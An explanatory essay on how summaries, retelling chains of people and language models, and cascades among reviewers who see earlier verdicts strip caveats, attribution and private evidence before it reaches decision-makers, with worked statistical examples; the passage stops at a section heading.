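# How summaries and intermediate reviews distort evidence before it reaches decision-makers

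## What can happen to evidence between its source and a decision

In large organisations, the people who make a decision seldom examine the evidence for it. One person runs the tests or interviews the witnesses and writes a report. A second person checks and shortens the report, a third combines it with several others, and the decision-maker reads one page or a single figure. Engineers, intelligence services, climate scientists and companies that test AI systems before release all report their findings this way.

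*Source evidence* means the original observations, test results, reports or transcripts, before anyone has condensed them. A *stage* is a step at which a person or a computer model receives evidence, changes or judges it, and passes something on. An *intermediate reviewer* judges evidence and passes on a verdict or a summary, but does not make the final decision. In the simplest case, each stage works only from the previous stage's output, and the decision-maker sees only the last version.

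Organisations condense information because nobody at the top could read all of it. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", in an essay excerpted in the Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015). In *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (1986), Huber and his co-author Richard Daft describe two ways organisations cope with the load. Routing means sending a message only to the few units that need it. Summarising means shortening the message, for instance by replacing a large set of numbers with their average, or a long report with its recommendations. Both require some discretion, which leaves room for delay and for what Huber and Daft call modification, which distorts the message's meaning. They define summarising as leaving the meaning intact, but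 the distinction is hard to draw in practice because whether the meaning has survived may depend on what the reader has to decide. They also note that a sizable literature deals with modification, but very little empirical work deals with summarising.

### Four kinds of change

Suppose a laboratory writes: "Of 60 seals, 57 held and 3 leaked. The seals will probably hold below freezing too. The supplier rates them to −20 °C, but we have not checked this." The next version of the report can differ from this one in four ways.

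- Omission is the absence of something that would matter to the decision: "We tested 60 seals", with no mention of the leaks.
- Loss of a caveat is the disappearance of a statement that limits how far anyone can trust a claim: "will probably hold below freezing" becomes "will hold below freezing".
- Reframing is a change in presentation that alters what the facts seem to imply while the facts stay the same: "3 of 60 leaked" becomes "95% of the seals held".
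- Loss of attribution is the disappearance of whoever made the claim: "the supplier rates them to −20 °C" becomes "they work down to −20 °C".

A lost caveat is technically an omission, but it deserves its own name because the claim remains and looks firmer than before. Reframing is hard to detect because someone who checks the new version against the old will find no false statement in it. Loss of attribution damages provenance, the record of where a claim came from and whether anyone checked it. If two colleagues repeat the supplier's figure without naming the supplier, a reader can easily count one unchecked claim as two confirmations.

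There is good experimental evidence that caveats are especially likely to be lost in retelling. *Lost in Transmission* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2024) reports experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to a spoken forecast of house prices in an unnamed American city, or of an unnamed retailer's revenue, and then recorded a voice message passing it on. The researchers separately varied the level of the forecast (a rise or a fall) and its reliability, for instance by having the speaker say "definitely" or "possibly". Other participants heard either the original or a retold version and then stated what they believed. After one retelling, listeners' beliefs were 34% less sensitive to the level of the forecast and 91% less sensitive to its reliability. Nearly all the retold messages mentioned the level, but only a third mentioned reliability.

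Retelling increased the influence of weak forecasts relative to strong ones. Listeners who heard the original forecasts moved their beliefs about half as far after a weak forecast as after a strong one, while those who heard retold versions moved them equally far after both.

This matters because a number without its caveats is hard to use. In the Deming Institute's *Some Points About Standard Error* (1971), the statistician W. Edwards Deming argued that a figure conveys information only if we know what is wrong with it. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that a decision-maker who does not know how strong the evidence is must guess, and if the guess is wrong, the experts have failed the person they advised.

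### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called the general process uncertainty absorption. It occurs when people draw conclusions from what they have seen and pass on "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself" (quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*). In March and Simon's example, a survey team turns completed questionnaires into statistical tables and circulates the tables.

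Sending round the tables instead of the questionnaires is proper and more practical. Anyone with a free month could go through the questionnaires, but if every manager did so, the organisation would have little time for other work. Absorption also helps people act together, because a department can plan around "the seals hold" more easily than around sixty test sheets and an argument about the supplier.

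The receiver can no longer judge whether the inference was correct. According to March and Simon, the receiver can still check whether the report is plausible, consistent with itself, and in agreement with other reports, but must otherwise rely on confidence in the source and knowledge of its biases. Agreement with other reports is a weaker test than it looks, because those reports may rest on the same tables.

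Doubt about the process that produced the conclusion has replaced doubt about the world, and the receiver may not feel this new doubt. Hansen and Borch found a strong form of this in finance, drawing on 182 interviews, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk. The models reduced their users' uncertainty about markets, but the users often could not explain how a model had reached its prediction, which Hansen and Borch call critical model uncertainty. With a table of survey results, by contrast, someone in the organization knows how to trace the figures back to the questionnaires.

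### The data processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on what later stages can achieve. Write S for the source evidence, S1 for a summary of it and S2 for a summary of that summary. The mutual information I(S; S1) measures how much a reader can learn about S from S1. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and it reaches its maximum if the reader could reconstruct S exactly. For a chain S → S1 → S2, the data processing inequality is

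I(S; S2) ≤ I(S; S1).

An editor who has only S1 to work from can make it clearer or better organised, but cannot add information about the source. Any fact in S2 that is missing from S1 is a guess.

The proof is short. The information that S1 and S2 jointly contain about S splits up in two ways:

I(S; S1) + I(S; S2 | S1) = I(S; S2) + I(S; S1 | S2).

The vertical bar means "for a reader who already has". The writer of S2 worked from S1 alone, so a reader who already has S1 learns nothing more about S from S2, and the second term on the left is zero. The inequality follows because the last term on the right cannot be negative.

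Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, apply the inequality to chains of summaries by people and language models. They stress that it guarantees only that information does not increase. A stage loses nothing if it forwards the text unchanged or rewords it without dropping any content.

Lost information does not always matter to the decision. The source evidence in a test programme includes the time of day of every measurement and the handwriting on the forms, and the decision may be no worse if a summary leaves out both.

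The inequality also assumes that each version depends on the source only through the version before it. Acharjee and colleagues adopt this assumption for modelling convenience. If a later reviewer can open the original file, the assumption fails and the inequality no longer applies. S2 can then contain more information about S than S1 did. In the extreme case, the reviewer discards the summary and attaches the source. The assumption also fails if the reviewer has independent knowledge of the matter, for example from having watched the tests.

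Another limit of mutual information is that it measures what a reader could recover if they knew exactly how the summary was produced. If a clerk swapped "pass" and "fail" on every line, the mutual information would be unchanged, because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it. Any other reader would get every result wrong. Reframing can similarly mislead a reader without removing any information from the page.

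### Twelve failures in a thousand tests

A correct summary can lead to a bad decision. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer runs 1,000 tests on a component and records 12 failures, a rate of 1.2%. Company policy is to accept any component with a failure rate under 2%, so the summary reads "failure rate 1.2%, limit 2%, accept". This is accurate, but it omits a fact recorded in the test log, that all 12 failures occurred in the 40 tests the engineers ran in the cold.

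| Conditions | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All other | 960 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |

If every test had the same chance of failure and no test affected another, the total number of failures among the 1,000 tests would contain all the information in the log about that chance. The order of the tests and the temperature in the room would add nothing. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic.

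The log is overwhelming evidence against the assumption that the failures are scattered at random. If 12 failures fell at random among 1,000 tests, the probability that all of them would land in one particular group of 40 is about 3 in a billion billion. The decision-maker needs this assumption to rely on the 1.2% figure, but can't test it from the figure alone, which is the same whether the failures are scattered or bunched.

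How much the missing row matters depends on where customers will use the component. If 4% of their use is in the cold, as in the engineers' tests, 1.2% remains a fair forecast of the failure rate. At the observed rates, the component exceeds the 2% limit once more than one use in fifteen is in the cold, and it fails 15% of the time if half of all use is in the cold. With only forty tests, the true failure rate in the cold could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, and even 17% is about eight times the limit.

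This case shows a difficulty with Huber and Daft's distinction between summarising and modification. They give replacing many numbers with their average as an example of a faithful summary, but here the average leaves out what a buyer in a cold country needs to know. The engineer who wrote the summary may not have known where the customers live, and the sales director, who does know, has probably never seen the log.

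### Compounding over several stages

People often estimate the damage from a long chain by multiplying the share of evidence kept at each stage. If each of five stages keeps 90% of what it receives, 0.9⁵ = 0.59, or 59%, of the original remains. The estimate is a useful warning that small losses add up, but it rests on two doubtful assumptions.

It assumes that every stage loses the same share. Yet the first summary of a long document has far more to cut than the fifth summary of a single paragraph, and measured loss curves, for both people and language models, contradict a constant rate. It also assumes independence, meaning that what one stage drops doesn't affect what the next drops. Suppose all five reviewers follow the same template, which has no room for test conditions. If the conditions make up a tenth of the original, the first reviewer removes them, the other four find nothing more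 to remove, and 90% survives. If each stage removed a different tenth of the original, only 50% would survive. Independence also fails when reviewers can see earlier verdicts and defer to them.

A more basic objection is that nobody can use the figure "59% of the evidence" without knowing which 59% it refers to. In experiments by Graeber and colleagues, a single retelling removed about a third of one kind of information and nine tenths of another. In the test example, the summary could keep 99% of the log and still omit the word "cold".

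### Limited capacity and the reporter's interests

Huber and Daft attribute distorted messages to the cognitive limitations and motivations of the people involved. Both can lead to the same message. For example, an engineer might write "1.2%, accept" because the form has only one line to fill, while a project manager might write it because their bonus depends on shipping by Friday.

Some people knowingly distort what they report to serve their own interests. Huber and Daft cite the political scientist Anthony Downs, who interviewed administrators in the 1960s and concluded that officials exaggerate the facts that favour them and play down those that do not when they report to superiors. Several laboratory and field studies support his conclusion. Other research in Huber and Daft's review found that people suppress bad news when the receiver might harm them for it, and that units held messages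 back when early delivery would have reduced the impact.

People can also lose evidence through limited capacity, without any motive to distort it, and experiments by Graeber and colleagues isolate this kind of loss unusually well. They paid participants according to how closely their retelling moved listeners' beliefs in the way the original had, so participants gained nothing by dropping the caveats. Asked afterwards, participants rated a forecast's reliability as important as its level, and 63% preferred that their bonus depend on how well they conveyed reliability. They could also recall the reliability accurately when asked, but it had not come to mind while they were speaking. When the researchers made participants tick both level and reliability before recording, and kept a reminder on the screen, participants no longer lost more information about reliability than about level.

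The participants were strangers speaking into a microphone about a city and a company they could not identify, and their careers were not at stake. An official writing a report has more time and usually more to lose, so the percentages may not apply. The finding about reminders probably applies in part, since a form with a compulsory box for test conditions would help the hurried engineer. The form would do much less for the project manager, who has not forgotten about the cold. In that case, the decision-maker needs a reviewer with no stake in the date, or access to the log.

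Issues in Science and Technology reports that some experts leave out their uncertainty on principle, because they feel that putting a number on it would convey more precision than the evidence warrants. These experts have time to include the caveat and gain nothing by dropping it, but the decision-maker still does not get it.

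## Retelling experiments with people and with language models

Graeber and colleagues measured how a forecast changes in a single retelling. To study several retellings in a row, researchers use a *transmission chain*. The first participant receives a text and passes on their own version, the second participant receives only that version, and so on. The researchers then compare the versions with the original. Recently they have also run chains of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which makes 50 or 100 steps practical.

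### Chains of people

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, introduced retelling experiments in *Remembering* (1932). Each participant read a passage twice, waited 15 to 30 minutes, and wrote down what they remembered for the next person to read. His best-known passage is "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story in which a war party invites two young men to join it. One refuses because he might be killed and his relatives do not know where he is. By the tenth version in a chain that Bartlett printed, he refuses because he has an old mother to support, and the story no longer mentions the ghosts. Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and that people replaced whatever seemed odd with something more familiar.

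Gordon Allport and Leo Postman used pictures in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). One person described a slide to a second who could not see it, the second told a third, and the chain ended after six or seven people. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers and police officers. About 70% of the details had gone after five or six retellings, with the steepest loss at the start. Allport and Postman gave names to three processes:

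- Levelling is the shortening of the account as details drop out.
- Sharpening is the growing prominence of the few details that remain.
- Assimilation is the bending of details towards what the teller expects. One slide showed a white man with a razor talking to a black man on an underground train. In more than half of the chains, the razor moved to the black man's hand at some stage.

These studies are better evidence that retelling distorts a story than of how much it does. Bartlett chose which chains to print, reported no statistics and gave fairly loose instructions. In 1967, Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson tested individual recall of "The War of the Ghosts" and found that people invented much less when told to be strictly accurate. Some of Bartlett's participants may have thought they were supposed to tell a good story. Allport and Postman's participants often spoke in front of an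 audience and had nothing at stake, whereas someone passing on a real warning at work usually has to answer questions about it.

Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier ran an experiment closer to ordinary conversation in *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (2015). They followed messages about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent, through chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and those in different chains grew less alike. People passed on judgements of the risk more reliably than facts. Each person stressed whatever fitted their existing view, which nudged the next person towards it.

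### A news article after a hundred retellings

When one language model does every retelling in a chain, the same preconceptions are present at each step, unlike in a chain of different people. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran such chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each step used a new instance with no memory of earlier steps. The prompt explained that the information came from an AI agent and continued, "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." Each text went through 100 separate chains of 100 steps.

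One text was an invented 195-word news article about the city of Riverside's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. In the article, Robert Tran, a councilman who voted against the plan, calls the timeline unrealistic and says the budget will likely increase. He points to a 2019 parks project that ran 40% over budget.

Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 items from the article. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 (34%) remained, in a text of about 50 words. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 steps. If items had kept disappearing at that rate, almost none would have been left after 100 steps. The compounding estimate is therefore badly wrong here, probably because every step used the same model and the same instruction.

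Some kinds of information lasted much longer than others. The half-life in the table is the number of steps after which half the chains have lost an item.

| Kind of item | Examples from the article | Share surviving 100 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, organisations, sums of money, quantities | Riverside, City Council, $4.7 million, 12,000 square feet | 50–100% | Over 100 steps |
| Dates, vote counts, people's names | September 2026, 6–3, Robert Tran | 25–50% | 7–57 steps |
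| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | 62% in favour, "likely to increase" | Under 25% | 1–3 steps |

Hedges, the words that mark a claim as uncertain, had a half-life of one step. That figure comes from two phrases in one article, and one of them, "acknowledged concerns", is hardly a hedge, so the figure can't be used to estimate how fast hedges disappear in general. It does agree with what Graeber and colleagues found for people.

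Unlike Bartlett's participants, the model was good at keeping numbers, at least those for money and floor space. The final texts contained about a third more tracked items per word than the original, so a reader who judges a summary by how many specific facts it contains would rate them highly.

The final version that Ghafouri and Ferrara later showed to readers distorts some of the facts it keeps. It warns of "a high probability of schedule delays and potential budget overruns of up to 40%". In the article, the worry about delays came from Tran, a political opponent, and the 40% was the overrun on a separate parks project. The final version attributes the worry to no one and presents the 40% as the worst case for the libraries. It also dates the start of the library project to January 2024, although the article gives no year.

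Ghafouri and Ferrara's own examples count against their conclusion that their chains delete information without replacing it. In another of their studies, a 37-word post by someone leaving a job on 15 March for a new one in Seattle became longer. The final version gives 15 March as the date the new job starts and adds that the writer is looking for housing near a light-rail line, although the original doesn't mention housing. The chains mostly shortened the library article, but a text that is already short gives a model little to cut.

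### Why hedges vanish while overconfident texts become milder

To study expressed certainty, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts of 55 to 60 words about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the link "speculative" and the boldest called it "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty), the texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and the lowest had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6. The four most cautious texts gained 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five boldest lost 1.3 to 2.6.

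Ghafouri and Ferrara measured different things in the two studies, which may explain why the sweetener texts did not all become bolder even though hedges were among the first things lost from the library article. They checked the library texts for particular phrases from the source, but rated the sweetener texts on their overall tone, whatever words produced it.

Deleting qualifying words could produce both results. Removing "might" makes a sentence firmer, while removing "irrefutable" makes it milder. The plain statement that remains scores somewhere near the middle. One of the boldest texts declared the results of sweeteners "certain and beyond question". By the end, the model had toned it down, without adding any hedges, to a single sentence saying that people use sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight.

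The model also added claims. One of the most cautious texts originally referred to "scattered observations" and included the caveat that preferences might shift elsewhere. Its final version cites "recent research" and includes the claim that people typically make up for the saved calories later in the day. The model probably took this from its training data, which contain a lot about sweeteners. Some of the convergence may therefore be towards the view of sweeteners it learned from those data, and texts on other subjects, which Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test, may not settle at 4.4.

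This kind of convergence harms strong claims as well as weak ones. If one engineer has proved that a seal fails in the cold and another has only a hunch, but both reports arrive in the same moderately confident tone, the reader can't tell from the tone which claim has the stronger evidence. The retold forecasts in Graeber and colleagues' experiments had the same problem.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, propose a way to measure such convergence. They take some property of a text, such as its length, and fit a straight line that predicts its value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

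final value = I + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves every text towards the same value, I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. A strength of 0 means that differences between the starting texts persist in full, and a strength of 1 means that the starting text does not affect where the chain ends. In the sweetener study, the spread shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6, so s was roughly 0.6/4.8, or 0.125, and the strength was just under 0.9.

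### Opinions without owners

Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts gave three views on how organisations should handle personal data: that wide access improves services, that it invites misuse, and that restraint earns people's trust. It introduced them with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes" and said that every approach has drawbacks. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned a trade-off.

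The 0.91 probably exaggerates the loss, because Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a view as present only if at least two of its keywords were, so a reworded view could count as lost. The final version they showed to readers is a numbered list of three trade-offs, and all three topics are still recognisable in it. But the list leaves out the people who hold the views, so a reader would not learn that people disagree.

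How much of an argument survived retelling also depended on whether it was presented with other arguments. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments about apartment buildings in residential areas and four about a controversial campus speaker. In each set, two were strong, meaning that they appealed to things most people think of unprompted, such as housing costs. The other two, the weak ones, were valid but less obvious. When four arguments appeared in one text, the strong ones kept 25% of their key phrases on average and the weak ones 14%. When each appeared alone, the difference almost disappeared. The environmental case for denser housing, a weak argument, kept 34% of its phrases alone and 14% alongside others. Whether an argument was for or against the proposal made no consistent difference.

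If this holds for technical reports, a secondary safety concern would be more likely to be passed on if it had its own memo than if it were listed fourth, below a more striking concern. But the evidence is thin because it comes from only eight arguments. Weak arguments lost 15 percentage points when they had to compete with others and strong ones lost 3, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

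### The final step, from model to human reader

Ghafouri and Ferrara added a step at the end of each chain in which the model had to share the information with a human reader. For the library article, the number of surviving items barely changed, staying just under nine, and nothing lost earlier in the chain came back.

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran retelling chains on social media posts about changing jobs, each written to express one emotion, and had a second language model classify the results. After 100 steps between models, 96% of the anxious posts were still classified as anxious. After the single step written for a human reader, only 27% were, and 55% had become hopeful. The share of angry posts still classified as angry fell from 94% to 59%, while joyful posts stayed joyful.

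The original posts were melodramatic, unlike test reports. Still, the model changed the message when the instruction named a different audience, even though the instruction did not ask it to cheer anyone up. A developer who checks only the messages between models would miss this change.

### What readers recalled and trusted

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text and gave them either the original or a final version. Readers of the original library article got 81% of answers right on four factual questions, and readers of the final version got 42%.

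Readers of the final version did worse because it left out two of the facts they were asked about, not because it was harder to remember. Only 2% gave the right number of jobs the project would create, and only 1% correctly identified who thought the timeline unrealistic. On the other two questions, about the cost and the level of public support, they averaged 83%, about as well as readers of the original did overall.

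The final version also gave its readers more of the article's figures than a typical one would have. It kept two of the four percentages, including the 62% support that one of the questions was about, while the average chain kept fewer than one.

Readers sensed that something was missing. They rated the final version 2.86 on a seven-point scale for whether it gave them enough information to form an opinion, compared with 3.49 for the original. For the text about the campus speaker, ratings of whether it presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46. Readers of the final version were less confident in their position than readers of the original, but their average position was the same.

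In the sweetener study, readers found the final versions more trustworthy than the originals, whether the original had been cautious (4.30 against 3.56) or bold (4.36 against 3.19). Ghafouri and Ferrara see a danger in text that becomes more credible as it loses substance. That is unfair to readers of the bold text, who were right to distrust an original that called its claims irrefutable and to prefer a bland sentence about calories. The cautious text supports the worry much better, because its final version contained a claim about eating habits that the source did not make, and readers found it more convincing (4.32 against 3.28). But both originals were exaggerated, so the study cannot show how readers would respond to a normal report that had lost a few caveats.

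### Whether people or models lose more

Acharjee and colleagues gave people and language models the same task, using more than 200 paragraphs from news reports, medical abstracts, court cases and similar sources. The first participant in each chain summarised a paragraph in 50 to 60 words, and four more in turn each summarised the previous summary at the same length. Some chains consisted only of people, and others only of copies of one of five models.

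The human chains did worse on most of the measures. Acharjee and colleagues devised three measures of their own, and a lower score is better on all three.

| Measure | What it averages over the chain | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information degradation rate | Change in meaning from each version to the next | 0.243 | 0.113–0.206 |
| Meaning preservation entropy | Uncertainty about whether each fact survives | 0.066 | 0.031–0.092 |
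| Cascaded hallucination propagation index | Probability that a version does not follow from the source | 0.543 | 0.178–0.337 |

A language model computes all three, and each has a flaw that matters for a chain of reports.

The degradation rate counts harmless rewording as loss. It also compares each version only with the one before it, so if the first summary drops the main finding and the next four copy that summary word for word, those four steps show no loss.

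The entropy measure adds −p log p for each fact, where p is the probability that the fact survives. This term is small when p is close to 1, as it should be, but it is also small when p is close to 0, so a chain that had certainly lost every fact would get the best possible score. For example, a fact with a 95% chance of survival adds 0.049, and a fact with a 1% chance adds 0.046.

The hallucination index measures invented content but not omissions. If a report says that engineers tested some seals and three leaked, the summary "Engineers tested some seals" is fully supported even though it omits the leaks. Acharjee and colleagues also report an entailment score, on which people again come last, but in every column it equals one minus the hallucination index, apart from rounding, so it isn't independent evidence.

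The paper contains other careless errors. According to its conclusion, the model-only chains drifted most, which contradicts its table, and its limitations section mentions one model where the table lists five. The table is probably more reliable, since the detailed discussion of the results agrees with it. If so, people asked to rewrite a short text five times in succession added more unsupported content than models did. This is plausible and fits what Bartlett saw. It doesn't follow that models are better at deciding what to keep, and none of the measures tracks caveats separately.

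Acharjee and colleagues also claim that chains mixing people and models beat chains of either alone. The mixed chains had only two steps, one by a person and one by a model, while the others had five. Fewer steps give less opportunity to lose information, so the comparison is not informative. Even with this advantage, the mixed chains scored slightly worse on the hallucination index than the best of the five models over five steps.

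### Instructions and capability

In their chains, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts of the text, which allowed the rest to be dropped. Perez and colleagues compared three other instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran 50-step chains with six models in common use in 2024, starting from 20 human-written texts, and tracked how the texts changed in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

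Texts converged more strongly when the instruction gave the model more freedom, most with "continue" and least with "rephrase". Perez and colleagues confirmed this in further experiments that varied only how much the model could change the text. Toxicity fell to almost zero in nearly every case, while rephrasing preserved the mix of positive and negative texts fairly well. Perez and colleagues did not check facts, so their study cannot show whether rephrasing preserves a test result.

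Their chains also show that testing a single step can miss later changes. A text's reading difficulty could stay the same after one step and change dramatically later. On one task, the model with the least toxic output after the first step no longer had the least toxic output after the ninth.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) found losses even in translation, which is supposed to preserve everything. Models translated texts into other languages and back. Distortion depended on the intermediate languages, including how similar they were to the original language and how common they were in the models' training data. It often grew when the chain included more languages or more models.

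Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested the opposite of Ghafouri and Ferrara's instruction. In six-step chains, each model had to pass on a complete work brief containing twelve invented facts, such as a task's owner, a deadline, a budget and a prohibited action. Zeng compared five formats, including free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and figure exact, and JSON, a standard format of labelled fields.

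DeepSeek-v4-flash, a capable model, preserved at least 97.3% of the facts across the chains in every format, and all of them in prose when it was instructed to be exact. Accuracy hardly changed when Zeng also asked the model to decide at each step which item was most urgent.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts after six steps, depending on the format. Converting the brief into JSON lost a fifth of the facts, but the next five steps lost only another 4.7 percentage points, compared with 21.8 points for free prose. Prose with the instruction to be exact did best overall, keeping 96% of the facts after the first step and 82% after the sixth. Zeng suggests that facts are less likely to go missing when a fixed set of labels gives each one a place.

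So a chain of language models does not have to behave like a game of telephone. The different instruction probably explains most of the gap between Zeng's results and Ghafouri and Ferrara's, but the two studies also used different models, texts and chain lengths, and neither tried both instructions on the same text. Zeng also tested the kind of facts that survive best, those with short, definite answers. None was a hedge or an attributed opinion, so a model that keeps every deadline and budget might still drop the "probably" in front of a test result.

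### From experimental chains to working reports

Organisations don't pass reports through a hundred summaries, so Ghafouri and Ferrara's results for the first few steps are the relevant ones for a chain of three to five stages. Hedges, quotations and percentages have half-lives of one to three steps, but most other losses would be less severe in such a short chain than the final figures suggest.

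In other respects, real chains probably lose more information. The experimental texts ran from a few dozen words to a few hundred, while a test report can run to hundreds of pages. Anyone who reduces it to a single page has to discard nearly all of it in one step, whatever the instruction, so Zeng's option of passing on everything isn't available. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well people or models choose what to keep when they have to cut that much.

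The instruction to share the important parts also gave no reader or purpose. The reader could have been a taxpayer, a builder or a council member, and each would want different facts about the libraries. Real summaries are usually written for a known reader and decision. Knowing these could lead the writer to keep a caveat that bears on the decision, or it could give the writer a reason to leave it out. These experiments tested neither possibility.

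Experiments that use one model for the whole chain also overstate how much retellings converge. Most of the convergence results come from a model that repeatedly processed its own output, whereas people with different opinions drifted apart in the triclosan study. An organisation that uses the same model at every stage will probably see similar convergence, with the same kinds of detail missing from every report. If it mixes models, or people and models, the losses may be less uniform and harder to predict.

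The most artificial feature of all these chains is that nobody could look at the source. In Zeng's last experiment, the name of a task's owner was replaced with a wrong one halfway through some of the chains with the small model. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of these chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about equally often in chains without the swap. The error did no measurable damage to the other eleven facts. A reviewer with the original brief could have corrected the name in seconds, but the models could not, because nothing else in their version indicated who the owner was.

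## Reviewers who can see earlier verdicts

In a transmission chain, only the first participant has evidence, and everyone else works from a text. Reviewers in organisations usually have some evidence of their own. A second engineer runs her own test before she signs the form, and a second doctor examines the patient again. This independent evidence ought to correct earlier mistakes, but it can go unused if the reviewers also see the earlier verdicts.

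*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard explanation. An *information cascade* is a sequence of decisions in which people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own information. Nobody in the model is lazy, timid or dishonest. One example is a paper submitted to several journals in turn. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected the paper should lean towards rejection, because the earlier referee presumably saw something wrong with it. Learning of a second rejection should make the referee lean further in that direction.

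### Why the third reviewer ignores her own test

Suppose a component is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and reviewers test it one after another. Each reviewer's test result is a *private signal*, meaning that the other reviewers cannot see it. The result is right 70% of the time, and the reviewers' errors are independent. Each reviewer sees all the earlier verdicts and then writes "sound" or "faulty".

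The first reviewer sees only her own result, so her verdict reveals it. If the second reviewer's result agrees with her verdict, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two results cancel and he is back at even odds. We assume for now that a reviewer at even odds follows his own result, so the second reviewer's verdict reveals his result too.

Now suppose both have written "sound", but the third reviewer's test indicates a fault. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the component is sound is

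(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 0.70.

The numerator is the chance of getting these three results from a sound component, and the second term in the denominator is the chance of getting them from a faulty one. The third reviewer should therefore write "sound", even though her own test indicated a fault. She would have written the same if her test had indicated no fault, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing about her test result from her verdict. He is then in the same position as she was, and so is every reviewer after him.

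Abhijit Banerjee independently reached the same conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). He imagined 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Common knowledge slightly favours A, but 99 of the 100 have private information that B is better. If the one exception chooses first, she goes to A. Her choice cancels out the second person's information, so the second person also chooses A because of its slight advantage, and everyone ends up in the worse restaurant.

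### How often a cascade is wrong

The first two results are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two reviewers start afresh. The first pair to agree settles the matter for everyone, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.155.

Adding reviewers does not reduce this figure, because on average only about three and a half of them put their own evidence on record before the cascade starts. If the reviewers worked separately and someone counted their votes, each extra pair would help.

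| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
| Majority of 3 separate reviewers | 21.6% |
| Majority of 5 | 16.3% |
| Majority of 11 | 7.8% |
| Majority of 21 | 2.6% |
| Long cascade, ties broken by own result | 15.5% |
| Long cascade, ties broken by a coin | 24.7% |

A hundred reviewers who see one another's verdicts are about as reliable as five who do not. The last row uses the tie rule from the two-choice example of Bikhchandani and colleagues, in which a person at even odds tosses a coin. This rule does more damage than it might seem to, because a second reviewer who tosses a coin sometimes discards a correct result. The third reviewer follows the second anyway, because the second reviewer's result probably did agree with the first's.

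These figures hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If all eleven used the same faulty test rig, the majority would be wrong much more often than 7.8% of the time.

### Evidence that never enters the record

Unlike retelling, which removes information that was once on the page, a cascade can keep evidence out of the file without deleting anything. Twenty reviewers can each write an honest verdict, and the file can reach the decision-maker word for word, but if the cascade started with the third reviewer, the file doesn't reflect what eighteen of them found. Checking the file against its sources would have caught the wrong name in Zeng's chains, but here it reveals no discrepancy. The reviewers absorb uncertainty, as March and Simon's survey team did, but they draw most of the inferences they pass on from other people's verdicts. A decision-maker who treats the twenty signatures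 as twenty independent checks is therefore badly mistaken about where the verdicts came from.

Reviewers may never gather some of the evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people who have to pay for information will gather it only until a cascade starts. The third reviewer can tell before she begins that no result would change her verdict, so she has little reason to spend a day on the test.

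A natural remedy is to give reviewers the earlier results along with the verdicts. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain that when people can see their predecessors' signals, the shared pool of evidence keeps growing and they eventually settle on the right choice. When they see only their predecessors' choices, the pool stops growing after a few people.

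Reviewers can achieve much the same by giving a probability instead of a yes or no. In the example, the third reviewer would put the probability that the component is sound at 70% if her test indicated a fault and at 93% if it did not, so the fourth reviewer could work out her result. This works only if she reports the figure accurately and he knows how good her test is.

The opposite remedy is to hide the earlier verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion might do well not to tell the second doctor about the first. The second doctor may then miss something the first noticed, but the patient can combine the two opinions afterwards.

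### What starts a cascade early and what breaks it

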